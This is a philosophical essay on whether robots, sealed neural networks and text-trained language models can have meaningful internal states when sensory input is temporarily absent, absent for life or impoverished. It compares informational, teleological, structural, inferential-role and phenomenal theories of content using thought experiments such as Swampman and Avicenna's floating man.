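# Meaningful internal states in machines with little or no sensory input

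## The question, and three ways sensory input can be missing

Artificial agents such as mobile robots and language models have internal states, which are patterns of activity or stored values that change as the system runs and shape its next output. The usual explanation is that such a state gets its meaning from the things that cause it through the senses. For example, a certain pattern in a robot's network means that a wall is ahead because walls regularly produce that pattern through a camera or range finder. This explanation is hard to apply when there is little or no sensory input. The problem matters to philosophers with theories of mental content, to roboticists, to people who study language models, and to synthetic phenomenology, a small research field that studies experience-like states in artificial agents.

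If someone covers the camera and range finders of a wheeled robot that has spent some weeks driving around an office, but leaves its neural network running, the network's activity may continue. Many designs for machine imagination contain a loop that can keep it going. The network predicts what sensory input would follow from a given movement, uses that prediction as its current input, and predicts again. Repeating this produces a series of movements and the sensations that would have accompanied them. Ron Chrisley, Rob Clowes and Steve Torrance describe the loop in the opening chapter of *Next Generation Approaches to Machine Consciousness* (2005), the proceedings of a symposium at the convention of AISB, a British AI society.

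With the caps on, the robot's states might be about the office as it was, the office as it is now, or nothing at all. The loop predicts what would follow from a left or right turn but doesn't rank the outcomes, so the robot could have meaningful predictions and still have no reason to move. Pentti Haikonen, an engineer who contributed to the same volume, argues that decisions require an emotional value system, or at least some distinction between pleasant and unpleasant. Jon Stening, Henrik Jacobsson and Tom Ziemke, who worked on a robot model with a loop of this kind, leave it to future work to let the robot's needs guide its actions and imagination.

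### Meaning and feeling

The content of an internal state is what the state is about, or what it represents as being the case. A state can be false only if it has content; otherwise it is just activity. For example, a state with the content "desk to the left" becomes false if someone carries the desk out of the office while the caps are on.

Grounding is whatever connects an internal state to what it is about, so that its meaning does not depend on an outside interpreter. An engineer can label a unit in the robot's network "desk", but that meaning comes from the engineer. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic grounding. They argue that the question of whether a machine's states have meaning of their own is about referential grounding, the connection between a state and the thing in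 the world it refers to.

A state is phenomenal if being in it feels like something, as having a toothache does. *Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents* (2026) separates this felt character from other things called consciousness, including wakefulness, the ability to report a state, and the availability of information throughout a system.

An offline state is one that arises while the senses are not driving the system. We can ask whether such a state means anything, and whether the agent feels anything in having it. People often treat these as one question, perhaps because in human life the answers usually coincide. When someone remembers a kitchen, the memory is about the kitchen, and having it also feels like something.

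Cognitive states and feeling can occur separately, at least in theory. In *Progress in machine consciousness*, a review of the field, Gamez (2008) gives the example of a robot that grounds its symbols in sensory data. Such a robot might really understand things and have other cognitive states without having any phenomenal states. Gamez also reports David Chalmers's claim that even thermostats may have simple conscious states. If Chalmers is right, we can infer little about a machine's higher functions from the presence of feeling. Similarly, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models have grounded internal states, but they decline to say whether those models understand anything or have mental properties.

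Not everyone accepts the separation of meaning from feeling. Calì (2022), in *Philosophical, Experimental and Synthetic Phenomenology*, presents synthetic phenomenology as a programme in which phenomenal content gives an agent's representations their reference. On that view, an unfelt state has no meaning of its own. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which opposes the idea of computational minds, also ties meaning closely to feeling, but through the body. It argues that hunger, pain and metabolic drives give an organism's situation its significance, and that purely computational systems have no such significance however well they behave.

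*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) describes a simulated agent with access to its body and its world only through a boundary of sensory signals. Misleading signals can make it believe that its actions are taking it towards a preferred state, and it will then keep returning to the same place. The paper infers that the agent has the feelings that go with an optimistic belief. The claim that the agent has a false belief is about content, and one can check it by altering the signals and watching where the agent goes. The claim that it has feelings goes further. By the paper's own account, an outside observer sees only a hijacked reward signal, and the problem of other minds remains. Since an unfelt belief would produce the same behaviour, there is good reason to ask about meaning before feeling.

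### The symbol grounding problem

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, gives the standard statement of the difficulty about meaning. He considers systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules based only on the symbols' shapes. An observer can interpret the symbols as being about horses or chess, and the problem is how that interpretation could belong to the system itself rather than depend on meanings in the observer's head. Harnad compares the system to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more Chinese words. His remedy starts with iconic representations, which are analogue copies of what an object projects onto the sense organs and allow a system to tell inputs apart. Categorical representations keep only the features that reliably separate horses from whatever one might confuse with them, and the name "horse"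 attaches to these. Other names can then inherit this connection to the senses. A person who knows horses and stripes, and who learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could recognise a zebra on first meeting one. The icons and categories do not mean anything by themselves, any more than the image in a camera does. For meaning, the names must also combine systematically into descriptions, in a system that can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. Harnad adds that even this does not guarantee subjective meaning.

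Harnad raised the symbol grounding problem for symbolic AI and saw neural networks as part of the solution. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that the problem also applies to language models, which compute over vectors (long lists of numbers), because one can ask how a vector gets its meaning just as Harnad asked how a symbol does. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), a system does not represent the meanings of its own symbols if statistical associations connect its representations to one another but nothing connects them to physical or experiential referents.

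*From Maps to Metabolism* also rejects sensors as a cure. It argues that they only convert the world into more symbols, leaving a robot as sealed off as the man in John Searle's Chinese Room, who answers Chinese messages by following rules about the shapes of symbols he does not understand. If so, covering the robot's camera takes no meaning away from its internal states, because they had none. But conversion alone cannot seal a system off, since an animal's senses also convert the world into nerve impulses, and nobody concludes that the animal is sealed off. The objection must therefore depend mainly on the paper's other claim, about hunger and metabolism.

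### Describing experience, modelling it and having it

Calì traces the term "synthetic phenomenology" to J. Scott Jordan, who introduced it at a workshop in Munich in October 1998, by analogy with synthetic biology. Jordan meant the design and construction of conscious systems on artificial hardware. Chrisley's later definition, in *Synthetic Phenomenology*, is broader. It covers any attempt to characterise the phenomenal states that an artefact has or models. It also covers any attempt to use an artefact to help specify phenomenal states, whether or not the artefact or anything else has them. This second use is helpful because we lack the vocabulary to describe experience in fine detail. For example, it is hard to say exactly how a room looks from one particular chair, but the state of a robot in that position might serve as a specification.

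Describing a robot's states from its own point of view is hard. In the AISB volume, Chrisley, Clowes and Torrance criticize earlier attempts, including Chrisley's own, for plotting a robot's actual or imagined sensations on a map of objective space. Such a map depends on an understanding of space that the robot may not have. The grounding problem arises here too, because the meaning a reader finds in the map may be the researcher's rather than the robot's.

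The phrase "has or models" in Chrisley's definition covers two very different things, which researchers call strong and weak machine consciousness. Torrance adapts these terms from Searle's distinction between weak and strong AI. Weak machine consciousness means modeling conscious states, or some aspects of them, usually to understand natural consciousness better. Strong machine consciousness means trying to build systems that have experiences. Gamez points out that a computer can model the price of gold without containing any gold, and a simulation of fear may be just as far from fear.

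He also divides the field more finely, into machines with the outward behaviour associated with consciousness, machines with its cognitive characteristics, machines with an architecture that some theory links to it, and machines that are phenomenally conscious. Only the last group clearly belongs to the strong programme. He lists imagination among the cognitive characteristics and notes that a model of it needs no external behaviour, which suits a system cut off from the world. Judged by its design alone, a robot that runs through a corridor "in its head" is therefore a result for the weak programme. Claiming it for the strong programme would take more evidence, and perhaps more definitions, because, as Torrance says, it is difficult even to state what strong machine consciousness is until somebody defines what counts as a machine.

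### Temporary absence, lifelong absence and impoverished input

In temporary absence, the agent had sensory input earlier but has none now. The robot with the capped sensors is in this position.

In lifelong absence, the agent has never had sensory input. A hypothetical example is a neural network with random connections, left running for a year on a sealed computer with no sensors and no data.

An agent with impoverished input receives some input, but it is narrow, coarse or indirect. A language model trained only on text receives many sentences about horses but never perceives a horse. A robot with only a few infrared readings would also count because, although its contact with the world is direct, it has very little of it.

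These conditions differ in kind, not just in degree, as the two versions of Harnad's dictionary example show. Learning Chinese from the dictionary as a second language is difficult, but people who decipher ancient scripts manage something close to it because they can draw on a first language and experience of the world. Harnad thinks that learning Chinese from the dictionary as a *first* language is impossible.

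During the robot's weeks in the office, training could adjust its network whenever a prediction differed from the actual sensor reading. After the sensors are capped, the prediction loop still relies on what the network learned from those corrections. The same loop in the sealed network would also turn one state into the next, perhaps in a very orderly way, but no reading has ever corrected it. Its outputs are predictions in name only, and they can't even be wrong about the corridor, because nothing ties the network's states to a corridor. The loop may therefore handle temporary absence of input well but do nothing for lifelong absence, so an experiment on a robot whose sensors once worked is evidence only about temporary absence. A mechanism that gave states content without any sensory history, however, would presumably also be available to agents that have one.

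The lifelong case is complicated because an individual with no sensory past may still have inherited feature detectors. Harnad allows that some of the detectors behind our categories may be innate, and an engineer could likewise write a detector into a machine that never gets to use it. Theories of content disagree about whether the history of a lineage or a designer can give a state content.

Language models trained only on text have impoverished input, but people with working senses wrote that text, so it carries indirect traces of the world. Harnad had already considered giving his first-language learner all of Chinese literature instead of the dictionary, and thought the task would be just as impossible. Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree about some models trained only on text, especially those later tuned with human feedback. They argue that such models stand in the right causal and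 historical relations to the world, and that adding images or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient. The dispute is over whether an indirect connection to the world is enough. It doesn't arise for the sealed network, which has no connection to the world, direct or indirect.

### The body as a source of input

"No senses" is ambiguous because it may or may not rule out interoception, the sensing of one's own body or internal resources, such as hunger in an animal or battery charge and motor temperature in a robot. Somebody who caps a robot's camera and range finders has probably left these internal channels open, and their signals are sensory input too. Recent designs treat them that way. The agent in *Body-Grounded Perspective Formation and Conative Attunement in Artificial Agents* (2026) has states that combine interoceptive signals with exteroceptive ones, which come from the outside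 world, and a signal of bodily viability anchors its point of view. The agent in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* reaches its simulated body and the world around it through the same boundary.

This matters for both questions about the capped robot. A battery reading can be right or wrong about the battery, so the robot may still have at least one state with content, sustained by a present cause. If the robot has a drive to keep its charge up, a low reading can also make the route to the charger better than the route to the window. Anyone who reports that a robot forms preferences "without senses" should therefore say whether it lacked only external input or had no input at all.

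The line is harder to draw with simulated bodies, because the "body" is a set of variables in the same computer as the network. A reasonable test is whether the variable changes for reasons outside the network that reads it. If simulated walking drains a simulated energy store, the energy level gives the network information it did not produce. If the network sets the level, it is reading its own output. *From Maps to Metabolism* would presumably count neither case as hunger, since it ties the significance of hunger to living organisms. The sealed network lacks even a battery gauge, so anything that might make it favour one state over another would have to come from its own activity.

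## What could give an internal state its meaning

The sealed network and the capped robot both keep turning one state into another. To decide whether any of those states has content, we need a theory of where content comes from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), such a theory should explain both why a state represents anything at all and why it represents one thing rather than another.

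A theory of meaning should also leave room for mistakes, which is difficult. Suppose that a state means whatever causes it, and that a unit in the robot's network becomes active near desks. If a low filing cabinet also activates the unit, we would like to say that the robot has mistaken the cabinet for a desk. But the cabinet is now one of the causes of the unit's activity, so on this theory the unit means "desk or low cabinet" and the robot is right. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this famous as the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reviews several attempts to separate the causes that determine a state's meaning from those that don't, and finds no general agreement on any of them.

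### A brain in a vat and a man from a swamp

Two thought experiments help to separate an agent's history from its present organisation. In one, a scientist removes a brain from its body, keeps it alive in a vat and connects its nerves to a computer, which sends the impulses that eyes, ears and limbs would have sent and adjusts them to whatever the brain tries to do. The brain has plenty of input, but it comes from a computer instead of from desks and trees. It matters whether the brain lived in a body until last night or grew in the vat. Hilary Putnam, who made the case well known, argued in 1981 that a brain that had always been in a vat could not think that it was in one, because nothing would connect its word "vat" to vats.

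In the other thought experiment, which Donald Davidson published in 1987, lightning hits a dead tree in a swamp and by coincidence creates an exact physical replica of Davidson, called Swampman. Swampman greets Davidson's friends and goes home to write philosophy, although he has never met anybody or learned a word. In a machine version, a power surge would happen to fill a blank computer's memory with exactly the numbers that make up the office robot's trained network. An engineer who copies the network on purpose does not create a Swampman, because the copy descends from something with a history. Davidson thought that Swampman at first means nothing by the sounds he makes, but could come to mean things as he builds up causal contact with the world.

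### Information

On the informational account, content begins with a reliable connection between a signal and its source. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines the connection by a conditional probability. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is whatever the receiver already knows. A petrol gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if, given the reading, there is certain to be some. The connection also has to be lawful. If two telephones happen to ring at the same moments, neither ring carries information about the other, however long the coincidence lasts.

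If the required probability were lower than 1, information could be lost along a chain. With a threshold of 0.9, C could carry the information that B, and B the information that A, at a probability of 0.91 each. The probability of A given C might then be only 0.91 × 0.91, or about 0.83, so C would not carry the information that A, even though both steps met the threshold. The robot's prediction loop is a chain of this sort. If each prediction has a 0.91 chance of being right and one error spoils everything after it, the chance of ten correct steps in a row is about 0.39.

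Patrick Suppes objects, in *Probability and information*, that real particle counters always miss some particles and sometimes click for no reason, yet it would be absurd to deny that their clicks give us information. Dretske does allow for some imperfection, because he calculates the probabilities against background conditions taken as fixed, such as the stiffness of the spring in a voltmeter, and ignores the remote possibility that the spring breaks. But noise in an infrared sensor is an everyday occurrence, so the strict definition would leave most robots with very little information. Ruth Millikan, Nicholas Shea and others have worked with weaker statistical connections instead.

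Information in this sense is always true, so Dretske uses learning to explain how a belief can be false. A child learning what a bird is sees birds and other things, and somebody corrects the child's mistakes, until a structure in the child's head responds consistently to the information that something is a bird. From then on, every activation of that structure means "bird", because that is what learning developed it to indicate. If an aeroplane activates it and the child calls the aeroplane a bird, the child has a false belief.

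The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal theories reports Fodor's objection that a misleading case could also have set off the structure during the lessons, so perhaps the child learned "bird or aeroplane". To rule this out, we seem to need the teacher's intention to teach "bird", but an intention already has content. A robot that learns from its own prediction errors has no teacher, so this part of the objection does not apply. However, its errors concern sensor readings rather than birds or desks, which raises a problem discussed later.

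With the caps on, the robot's "desk to the left" state no longer depends on where the desk is, so it carries no information about the desk's present position. It may still carry information about the past, as fingerprints do about who handled a gun. Whether it still means "desk to the left" depends on how the robot's imagining works. If the prediction loop reactivates the structure that training shaped to respond to desks on the left, the state keeps that meaning. If the loop runs in separate parts of the network that no desk ever activated, those parts have no learned role that could give them that meaning. Anyone applying this account to a real robot therefore needs to find out whether its perception and imagination share internal states.

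The sealed network's states carry no information about horses, corridors or anything else outside the computer, because the two probabilities in the definition are equal for any such fact. Its states carry information about its earlier states, since each state follows from the one before, but no learning gave them the function of carrying it. Dretske allows for concepts that an organism has from birth, but that exception does not apply to a network with random connections.

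When a machine has little sensory input, its internal states have coarse content. Suppose that a certain infrared reading comes from a wall seven times out of ten and from a cabinet otherwise. The reading carries the information that there is an obstacle ahead, but not that the obstacle is a wall, because the probability of a wall given that reading is only 0.7. Training could develop a structure that means "obstacle".

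A brain that was put in the vat last night keeps the contents it learned, but most of its beliefs about its surroundings are now false. A brain that grew in the vat would have learned by developing structures that respond to the computer's signals, so its "desk" thoughts would be about some part of the program, and many of them would be true. Swampman's eyes pick up information about the swamp at once, but he has no beliefs yet because he has learned nothing.

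Fodor's own theory doesn't require the learning history. Roughly, a state means "dog" if it is a law that dogs cause it, and if anything else that causes it does so only because dogs do, while dogs would still cause it if nothing else did. A fox, for example, causes the state only because dogs cause it and a fox can look like a dog. Swampman could meet these conditions from his first moment. The brain in the vat is harder for the theory to handle, because a computer that stimulates nerve cells directly can cause the state whether or not dogs can. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised the same difficulty about microelectrodes.

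### Function

Teleological theories explain content by biological function. On the usual view, an item's function is whatever earlier items of its kind did that led natural selection to preserve the kind. This allows for malfunction, since a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can't secrete any. Teleological theories explain false representations in the same way, as failures to perform a function.

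Theorists disagree about which mechanism's function determines a state's content. Millikan looks at the mechanism that uses the state, which she calls its consumer. The state's content is the condition that had to hold for the consumer to succeed in the way that explains why such consumers survived. Karen Neander looks at the mechanism that produces the state, and takes a sensory state to represent whatever selection shaped that mechanism to respond to. Suppose a frog darts out its tongue at something small, dark and moving. For Millikan, the frog's visual state means that frog food is there, since darting out the tongue was only useful when it caught food. For Neander, it means that something small, dark and moving is there, because the frog's eyes aren't sensitive to nutrition and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that frogs never had. In an online discussion, *Was Psychosemantics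 a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan doubts that any informational or teleological theory picks out the fine-grained contents that we usually assume. If she is right, we may be able to say that a robot's state concerns desks without being able to say exactly what it represents about them.

Functions can come from learning as well as from evolution. David Papineau and Dretske both allow this, and Justin Garson would include brain processes that keep some connections and eliminate others. I think training a network by correcting its errors is similar enough to individual learning that a teleological theorist could reasonably accept it as a source of functions. It is less clear whether this training counts as selection, because it adjusts one set of connections instead of choosing among competitors.

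The capped robot is an easy case for these theories. An item keeps its function even when it can't perform it, so the robot's states keep the contents that training gave them. But some theorists tie functions to recent selection, so on their view an emu's wings no longer have the function of flight. Similarly, if the robot's connections kept changing for years under the caps with nothing to correct them, its states might gradually lose their old functions.

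An individual's internal state can be about something the individual has never encountered if its ancestors encountered it. Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleological theories, is an extreme example. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things produce and that they enjoy. Every morning these kimu climb the nearest hill to see something red, and so escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state means that the place is free of snorf, even in a kimu that has never met a snorf and could not recognise one. Pietroski finds this absurd, but Millikan accepts it. On Neander's theory, the state just means "red".

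The sealed network has no ancestors and no training, so its states have no functions and no content. A detector that an engineer writes into a sealed machine does have a function, but it comes from the engineer's intentions. A theory of where content originally comes from can't rely on those intentions.

Narrow input can also make it unclear what a state represents. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them along the earth's magnetic field, down towards sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. They have misrepresented the sediment if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but they have made no mistake if the function is to indicate the local magnetic field. In 1986 Dretske suggested that only a creature able to learn ever more ways of detecting the same distant thing can definitely represent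 that thing. A robot with one kind of infrared sensor and no way of adding others would fail this test.

Neander's solution is to ask which response was a means to the other. Selection favoured eyes that respond to light from an object because this was a way of responding to the object, so the state represents the object and not the light. This works less well for the office robot. If training only corrected its predictions of the next sensor reading, then responding to walls was a means of predicting readings, and its states would seem to represent readings. If training also penalised collisions, its states could represent the walls.

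A brain that grew in the vat would still have inherited visual mechanisms with evolved functions, and a newly removed brain would also have its learned contents. Swampman has neither, so teleological theories imply that he has no thoughts. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of colleagues in which this implication was the most important reason for rejecting such theories. Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition that Swampman has thoughts is wrong. People in 1700 could imagine water that was not H2O, even though such water was impossible. Papineau replies that his theory concerns the actual world, so a merely possible Swampman with thoughts is no objection to it. Bence Nanay drops the appeal to history and says, roughly, that a trait has a function if performing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Gualtiero Piccinini ties functions to an organism's goals,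 including survival, which comes close to the idea that meaning comes from a concern to stay alive.

### Structure

Robert Cummins and Shea both think structure can help give an internal state its meaning. A map of the office represents the office partly because the distances between marks on the map correspond to the distances between desks. Similarly, the robot's states might represent places if the transitions among the states correspond to the routes among the places. More exactly, such a correspondence pairs states with things so that whenever two states stand in a certain relation, the things paired with them stand in a corresponding relation.

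If an internal state gets its meaning from its place in a network's structure, it keeps that meaning when the cameras are covered, because covering a camera does not rearrange the network. This account also works well when input is poor. A single infrared reading can't distinguish a desk from a wall, but the order of readings as a robot drives around may be enough to build a good map.

Error is harder to explain. If a structure represents whatever it matches, then after someone moves a desk, the robot's map no longer matches the office and seems to represent some other room correctly. Cummins therefore distinguished a representation's content from its target, the thing the system applies it to. The robot errs when it applies a map of the old layout to the rearranged office. But something other than the map's structure must then determine the target.

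### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. His objection applies equally to the view that structure alone gives internal states their content.

Suppose a system has three states, A, B and C, and we know only their order. Three desks at different distances from the door also have an order, so A could stand for the nearest, B for the middle one and C for the farthest. The states could equally well stand for three days of the week, or three chairs in order of weight. Even with the desks alone, there are six ways to pair states with desks, and each puts the desks in some order.

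The same construction works for structures of any size. Given n states with a relation R among them and any n objects, we can pair each state x with a different object f(x), then define a relation S that holds between f(x) and f(y) exactly when R holds between x and y. In mathematics a relation is a set of ordered pairs, so S always exists, and the objects under S have the same structure as the states under R. Saying that the states mirror some structure among the objects therefore implies only that there are enough objects.

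A structuralist can refuse to count relations invented for the purpose. If distance from the door is the only relation allowed, only two of the six pairings remain, because "before" could correspond to "nearer" or to "farther". A map with a thousand places and several kinds of relation will match very few things by accident. But if it is a map of an office, it will also perfectly match an identical office on the floor above. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal theories makes a similar point about photographs of identical twins. A picture is of Judy and not Trudy because Judy played the right part in producing it, however alike the twins look.

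The way a system uses its states to guide action narrows the choice further. Suppose that the robot steers past the three desks in turn, and that A, B and C each set the direction of the next move. If it gets through without a collision, the correspondence between its states and the desks helps to explain why, while the correspondence with the days of the week does not. Shea's theory similarly requires the system to exploit a correspondence between its internal states and the world to produce some outcome. The system must produce that outcome reliably, from different inputs and in different conditions. Natural selection, learning or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival must have stabilised it, although Shea also accepts functions that come from design.

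If an agent cannot act, this reply can rely only on the agent's past actions. The capped robot can still drive blindly, and its map can still guide it to the door or into a wall. If an engineer also disconnects its motors, its earlier weeks of driving still show which office the map was for. But this helps only if past use can count towards meaning, because the robot's present organisation would be the same whichever floor it had worked on.

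The sealed network has no past use that could give its states meaning. What its states would be useful for if someone gave it a body depends on the wiring. The same output could turn a wheel to the left, turn it to the right or start a coffee machine, and each wiring would match the network's structure to different things. The states also guide one another, but this only adds relations among them, and Newman's construction applies just as easily to the larger structure. At most, the states seem to have abstract content, such as that something lies between two other things, with nothing to determine which things.

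Swampman has Davidson's structure immediately and can use it to find his way out of the swamp. Whether his internal states have content at his first step or only after some success depends on whether present use is enough to give them content. For the newly removed brain, past and present use conflict, because its past use connects its map of the office to a real office, while its present use affects only the computer's simulation of one.

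### Inferential role

According to the inferential-role account, a state gets its meaning from the part it plays in reasoning. For example, a state means "P and Q" if it leads the system to accept P and to accept Q, and if accepting both puts the system in that state. Some philosophers include only relations among internal states in this role. Others also include relations to perception and action, which makes the account depend on contact with the world, much as informational theories do.

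If the role is purely internal, covering the robot's camera does not change what its states mean, and Swampman and the brain in the vat both think what Davidson would have thought in the same internal condition. The account is also one of the few on which a system that has never had sensory input could have definite content. A sealed machine with suitable transitions might have states that mean "and", "not" or "the next number". David Chalmers's pure thinkers, imaginary beings that reason without ever having sensed anything, might have such states too. A network with random connections probably would not, since its transitions are unlikely to follow any rule of inference.

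Content about particular things is much harder to get this way. Harnad's learner with the Chinese–Chinese dictionary could master every connection between words and still not know which word means "horse". Newman's objection also applies, since a set of inferences is another structure. Suppose we swap "left" and "right" everywhere in the robot's reasoning. The inference from "the desk is to the left of the door" to "the door is to the right of the desk" is still valid after the swap. The reasoning alone therefore doesn't determine which word refers to which side, and settling that requires someone to look at the desk or reach for it.

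Internal role also makes mistakes difficult to explain. If a state's role consists of the transitions it actually tends to cause, a bad inference is part of the role and helps determine the meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleological theories makes the general point that an item can't have a causal role while lacking the disposition that makes up the role. Defining the role by the transitions the system is supposed to make would solve the problem, but meaning would then depend on function again, and probably on history.

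### Experience itself

Phenomenal intentionality is content that a state has because of what it is like to be in that state. Pitt (2024) argues in *The Quality of Thought* that thinking is a kind of experience with its own character, and that different thought contents are different varieties of that character. On this view, thinking that a desk is to the left feels different from thinking that it is to the right, and the difference in feeling is the difference in content. The position is internalist, so two thinkers with exactly the same experiences have the same thoughts, regardless of their surroundings or past.

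It may seem mysterious that an experience is about anything outside itself. Kenneally (2018), in *Intentionality from Structure*, compares the elements of experience to paints. A dab of paint is not about anything, but paints in the right arrangement can make a picture of a battle. In the same way, simple felt qualities could be organised into an experience of a desk without any relation to a real desk. But a picture of a battle need not be of any particular battle. Similarly, if an experience presents a desk with a scratched top, and there are two such desks in the building, its felt character does not seem to determine which one it is about. Kenneally's subjects for further work include adding tracking relations, which would connect experience to things in the world.

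On this account, whether a machine's states have meaning depends on whether they are experiences. If the capped robot's states are experiences, they have content with or without the camera. The same would be true of a sealed network that somehow had experiences, while a robot without experiences would have no contentful states, however good its sensors. Pitt recommends agnosticism about how experience relates to physical reality, and defends the account by arguing that we know our own thoughts from the inside. We can't know a robot's states that way, so the account gives us no way to find out whether they mean anything.

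If experience gives internal states their meaning, a brain in a vat with the right experiences thinks about desks and is wrong about them. Swampman strongly supports this account if we accept that a person's experience depends only on their present physical state. He would then have a sensation of red when he looks at a red flower. It would presumably seem to him that something is red, and that is a state with content. Teleological theorists reply in two ways. Dretske denied that experience depends only on present physical state, while Neander and Papineau deny that a conscious being must have states with genuine content.

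### Past contact and present organisation

Learned information and function depend on past contact with the world, by the agent or, for inherited mechanisms, by its ancestors. Internal inferential role, bare structure and phenomenal intentionality depend on how the agent is now. Shea's theory requires present structure and, in most cases, a past in which that structure helped the agent succeed. Fodor's theory requires laws that connect the agent's states to things outside it, but it doesn't depend on the agent's past.

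The capped robot has a past and an intact network, so it can have meaningful states on every account except phenomenal intentionality, which makes the answer depend on whether the robot feels anything. The sealed network has only its present organisation, and Newman's objection implies that it has abstract content at best, unless it has experiences.

| Account | What content depends on | Temporary absence | Lifelong absence | Impoverished input |
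|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational (Dretske) | A lawful connection to the world during learning | Content survives if offline states reuse structures that learning shaped | No content about the outside world, unless the agent has innate concepts | Content is as coarse as the signal |
| Teleological (Millikan, Neander) | A history of selection or training | Content survives, because functions do not lapse when sensors fail | Possible with inherited mechanisms; none for a random network | Possible, but the state may represent the signal rather than its source |
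| Structural, without use | Present relations among states | The structure survives, but nothing determines its target | Abstract content at most | Potentially rich structure with no definite target |
| Structural, with use (Shea) | Present relations, and usually past success in acting | Content survives, because past use determines the target | None without past use, unless a designer supplies the function | Rich content if the structure helps the agent to act |
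| Inferential role, internal only | Present transitions among states | Content stays the same | Logical or mathematical content, if the transitions follow suitable rules | Rich connections among descriptions, with nothing to connect them to particular things |
| Phenomenal intentionality (Pitt, Kenneally) | Present experience | Content if the state is an experience | Content if the state is an experience | Content if the state is an experience |

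## Systems that never had sensory input

On most accounts of content, the sealed network's states are about nothing outside the computer. At best they have abstract content, such as logical or mathematical content, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether a being with only this kind of content could think. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024) collects some of the classic statements. Aristotle wrote that "the soul never thinks without an image." Aquinas held that nothing is in the intellect unless it was first in the senses, and Hume held that all our simple ideas come from simple impressions. But Plato believed that we can think about the forms before we have bodies, and Descartes believed that the pure intellect works independently of the senses.

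Aristotle and Aquinas were talking about human beings. Chalmers points out that both held that angels can think without senses. Ruling out thought in a machine that has never had sensory input requires the much stronger claim that every possible thinker must have had senses. Chalmers attacks this stronger claim.

### The floating man

In the eleventh century the philosopher Avicenna (Ibn Sina) imagined a man who comes into existence all at once, fully grown and floating in space. His eyes are covered, he feels no current of air, and his limbs are too far apart to touch. Avicenna thought that this man would still affirm that he exists, but not that he has limbs or that anything is around him. On a common interpretation, Avicenna wanted to show that the self is distinct from the body. Matthew of Aquasparta later used the case to argue that self-consciousness does not require sensory knowledge.

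Like Swampman, the floating man has no past, so he can't be relying on earlier sensations. But he does have working eyes and a sense of touch, even though they have nothing to respond to. He might also feel the position of his limbs or his heart beating, and he may be able to form mental images. The case therefore suggests only that someone can think without using the external senses. An empiricist could accept that and still hold that thinking depends on having senses, or on the capacity for imagery that usually comes with them.

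### Pure thinkers

Chalmers describes a pure thinker, which lacks even the sensory capacities that the floating man keeps. It can think but has never been able to sense, and it has no visual or similar imagery. He defines sensing broadly, which makes the possibility of a pure thinker harder to defend. A capacity counts as a sense if it supplies input from the outside world, involves sensory experience, or uses analogue representations, as a picture does. Bodily senses also count, so a robot with only a battery gauge would not be a pure thinker. The sealed network meets the sensory part of the definition as long as nothing in its activity amounts to imagery, but it may not be able to think.

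Chalmers wants to refute the thesis that, necessarily, any being that thinks has or once had the ability to sense. A single possible pure thinker, a being that thinks without ever having been able to sense, would refute it. There are no known human examples. Helen Keller was deaf and blind but had touch, smell, taste and her bodily senses. Chalmers thinks it very likely that a human born with no senses at all would never develop the ability to think.

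Chalmers starts from what we can conceive. We can imagine an AI system with no inputs or outputs that judges that one plus one is two, and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Nothing about this seems contradictory. Chalmers then appeals to the principle that whatever is conceivable at first sight is possible unless there is a defeater, meaning a reason to think either that we have not really conceived it or that conceiving it does not show that it is possible in this case.

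The objection that worries Chalmers most is that thinking may have a hidden essence. Just as people discovered that water is H2O, we might discover that all thinking involves some underlying state that requires senses. A machine without senses would then only be doing something that resembles thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He replies that our concept of thinking is less tied to human beings than this suggests, since a Martian could think very differently from us. He adds that even if he is wrong about that, a machine that schminks would be on a par with a human who thinks.

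Chalmers also finds no good candidate for the hidden essence. Lawrence Barsalou and Jesse Prinz have argued that all human concepts, even mathematical ones, have a sensory basis. According to Chalmers, the psychological evidence supports this for some concepts but counts strongly against it for mathematical ones, and Barsalou himself allows that AI systems might have concepts without a sensory format. Externalists hold that what we think depends on our surroundings. Putnam's arguments make this plausible for thoughts about water, but they do little to show that nobody could think about the number two without the right surroundings. Chalmers replies similarly to theories that make tools, the body or movement part of thinking, saying that the usual arguments for them show at most that some thinking is like this.

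### Conceivable or possible?

Chalmers calls these arguments quick and far from conclusive. One weakness is that he mainly discusses Putnam's and Tyler Burge's versions of externalism. Dretske and Millikan make content depend on history for a different reason, which is to explain how a state can be wrong. "Two plus two is five" needs that explanation as much as "there is a desk to the left" does. When we imagine a sealed machine judging that one plus one is two, we already assume that its state is a judgement about numbers, and Dretske and Millikan would ask what makes it one. If either of them is right about all content, a pure thinker with no suitable history is conceivable but impossible, like water without hydrogen.

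The history that a teleological theory requires need not be sensory, though. Suppose engineers run thousands of programs that receive no input and print sums. They copy the programs whose sums are correct, with small random changes, and delete the others. After many generations without input, a program might have states whose function is to stand for numbers. A teleological theorist could perhaps accept this program as a pure thinker about arithmetic while denying that the random network thinks about anything.

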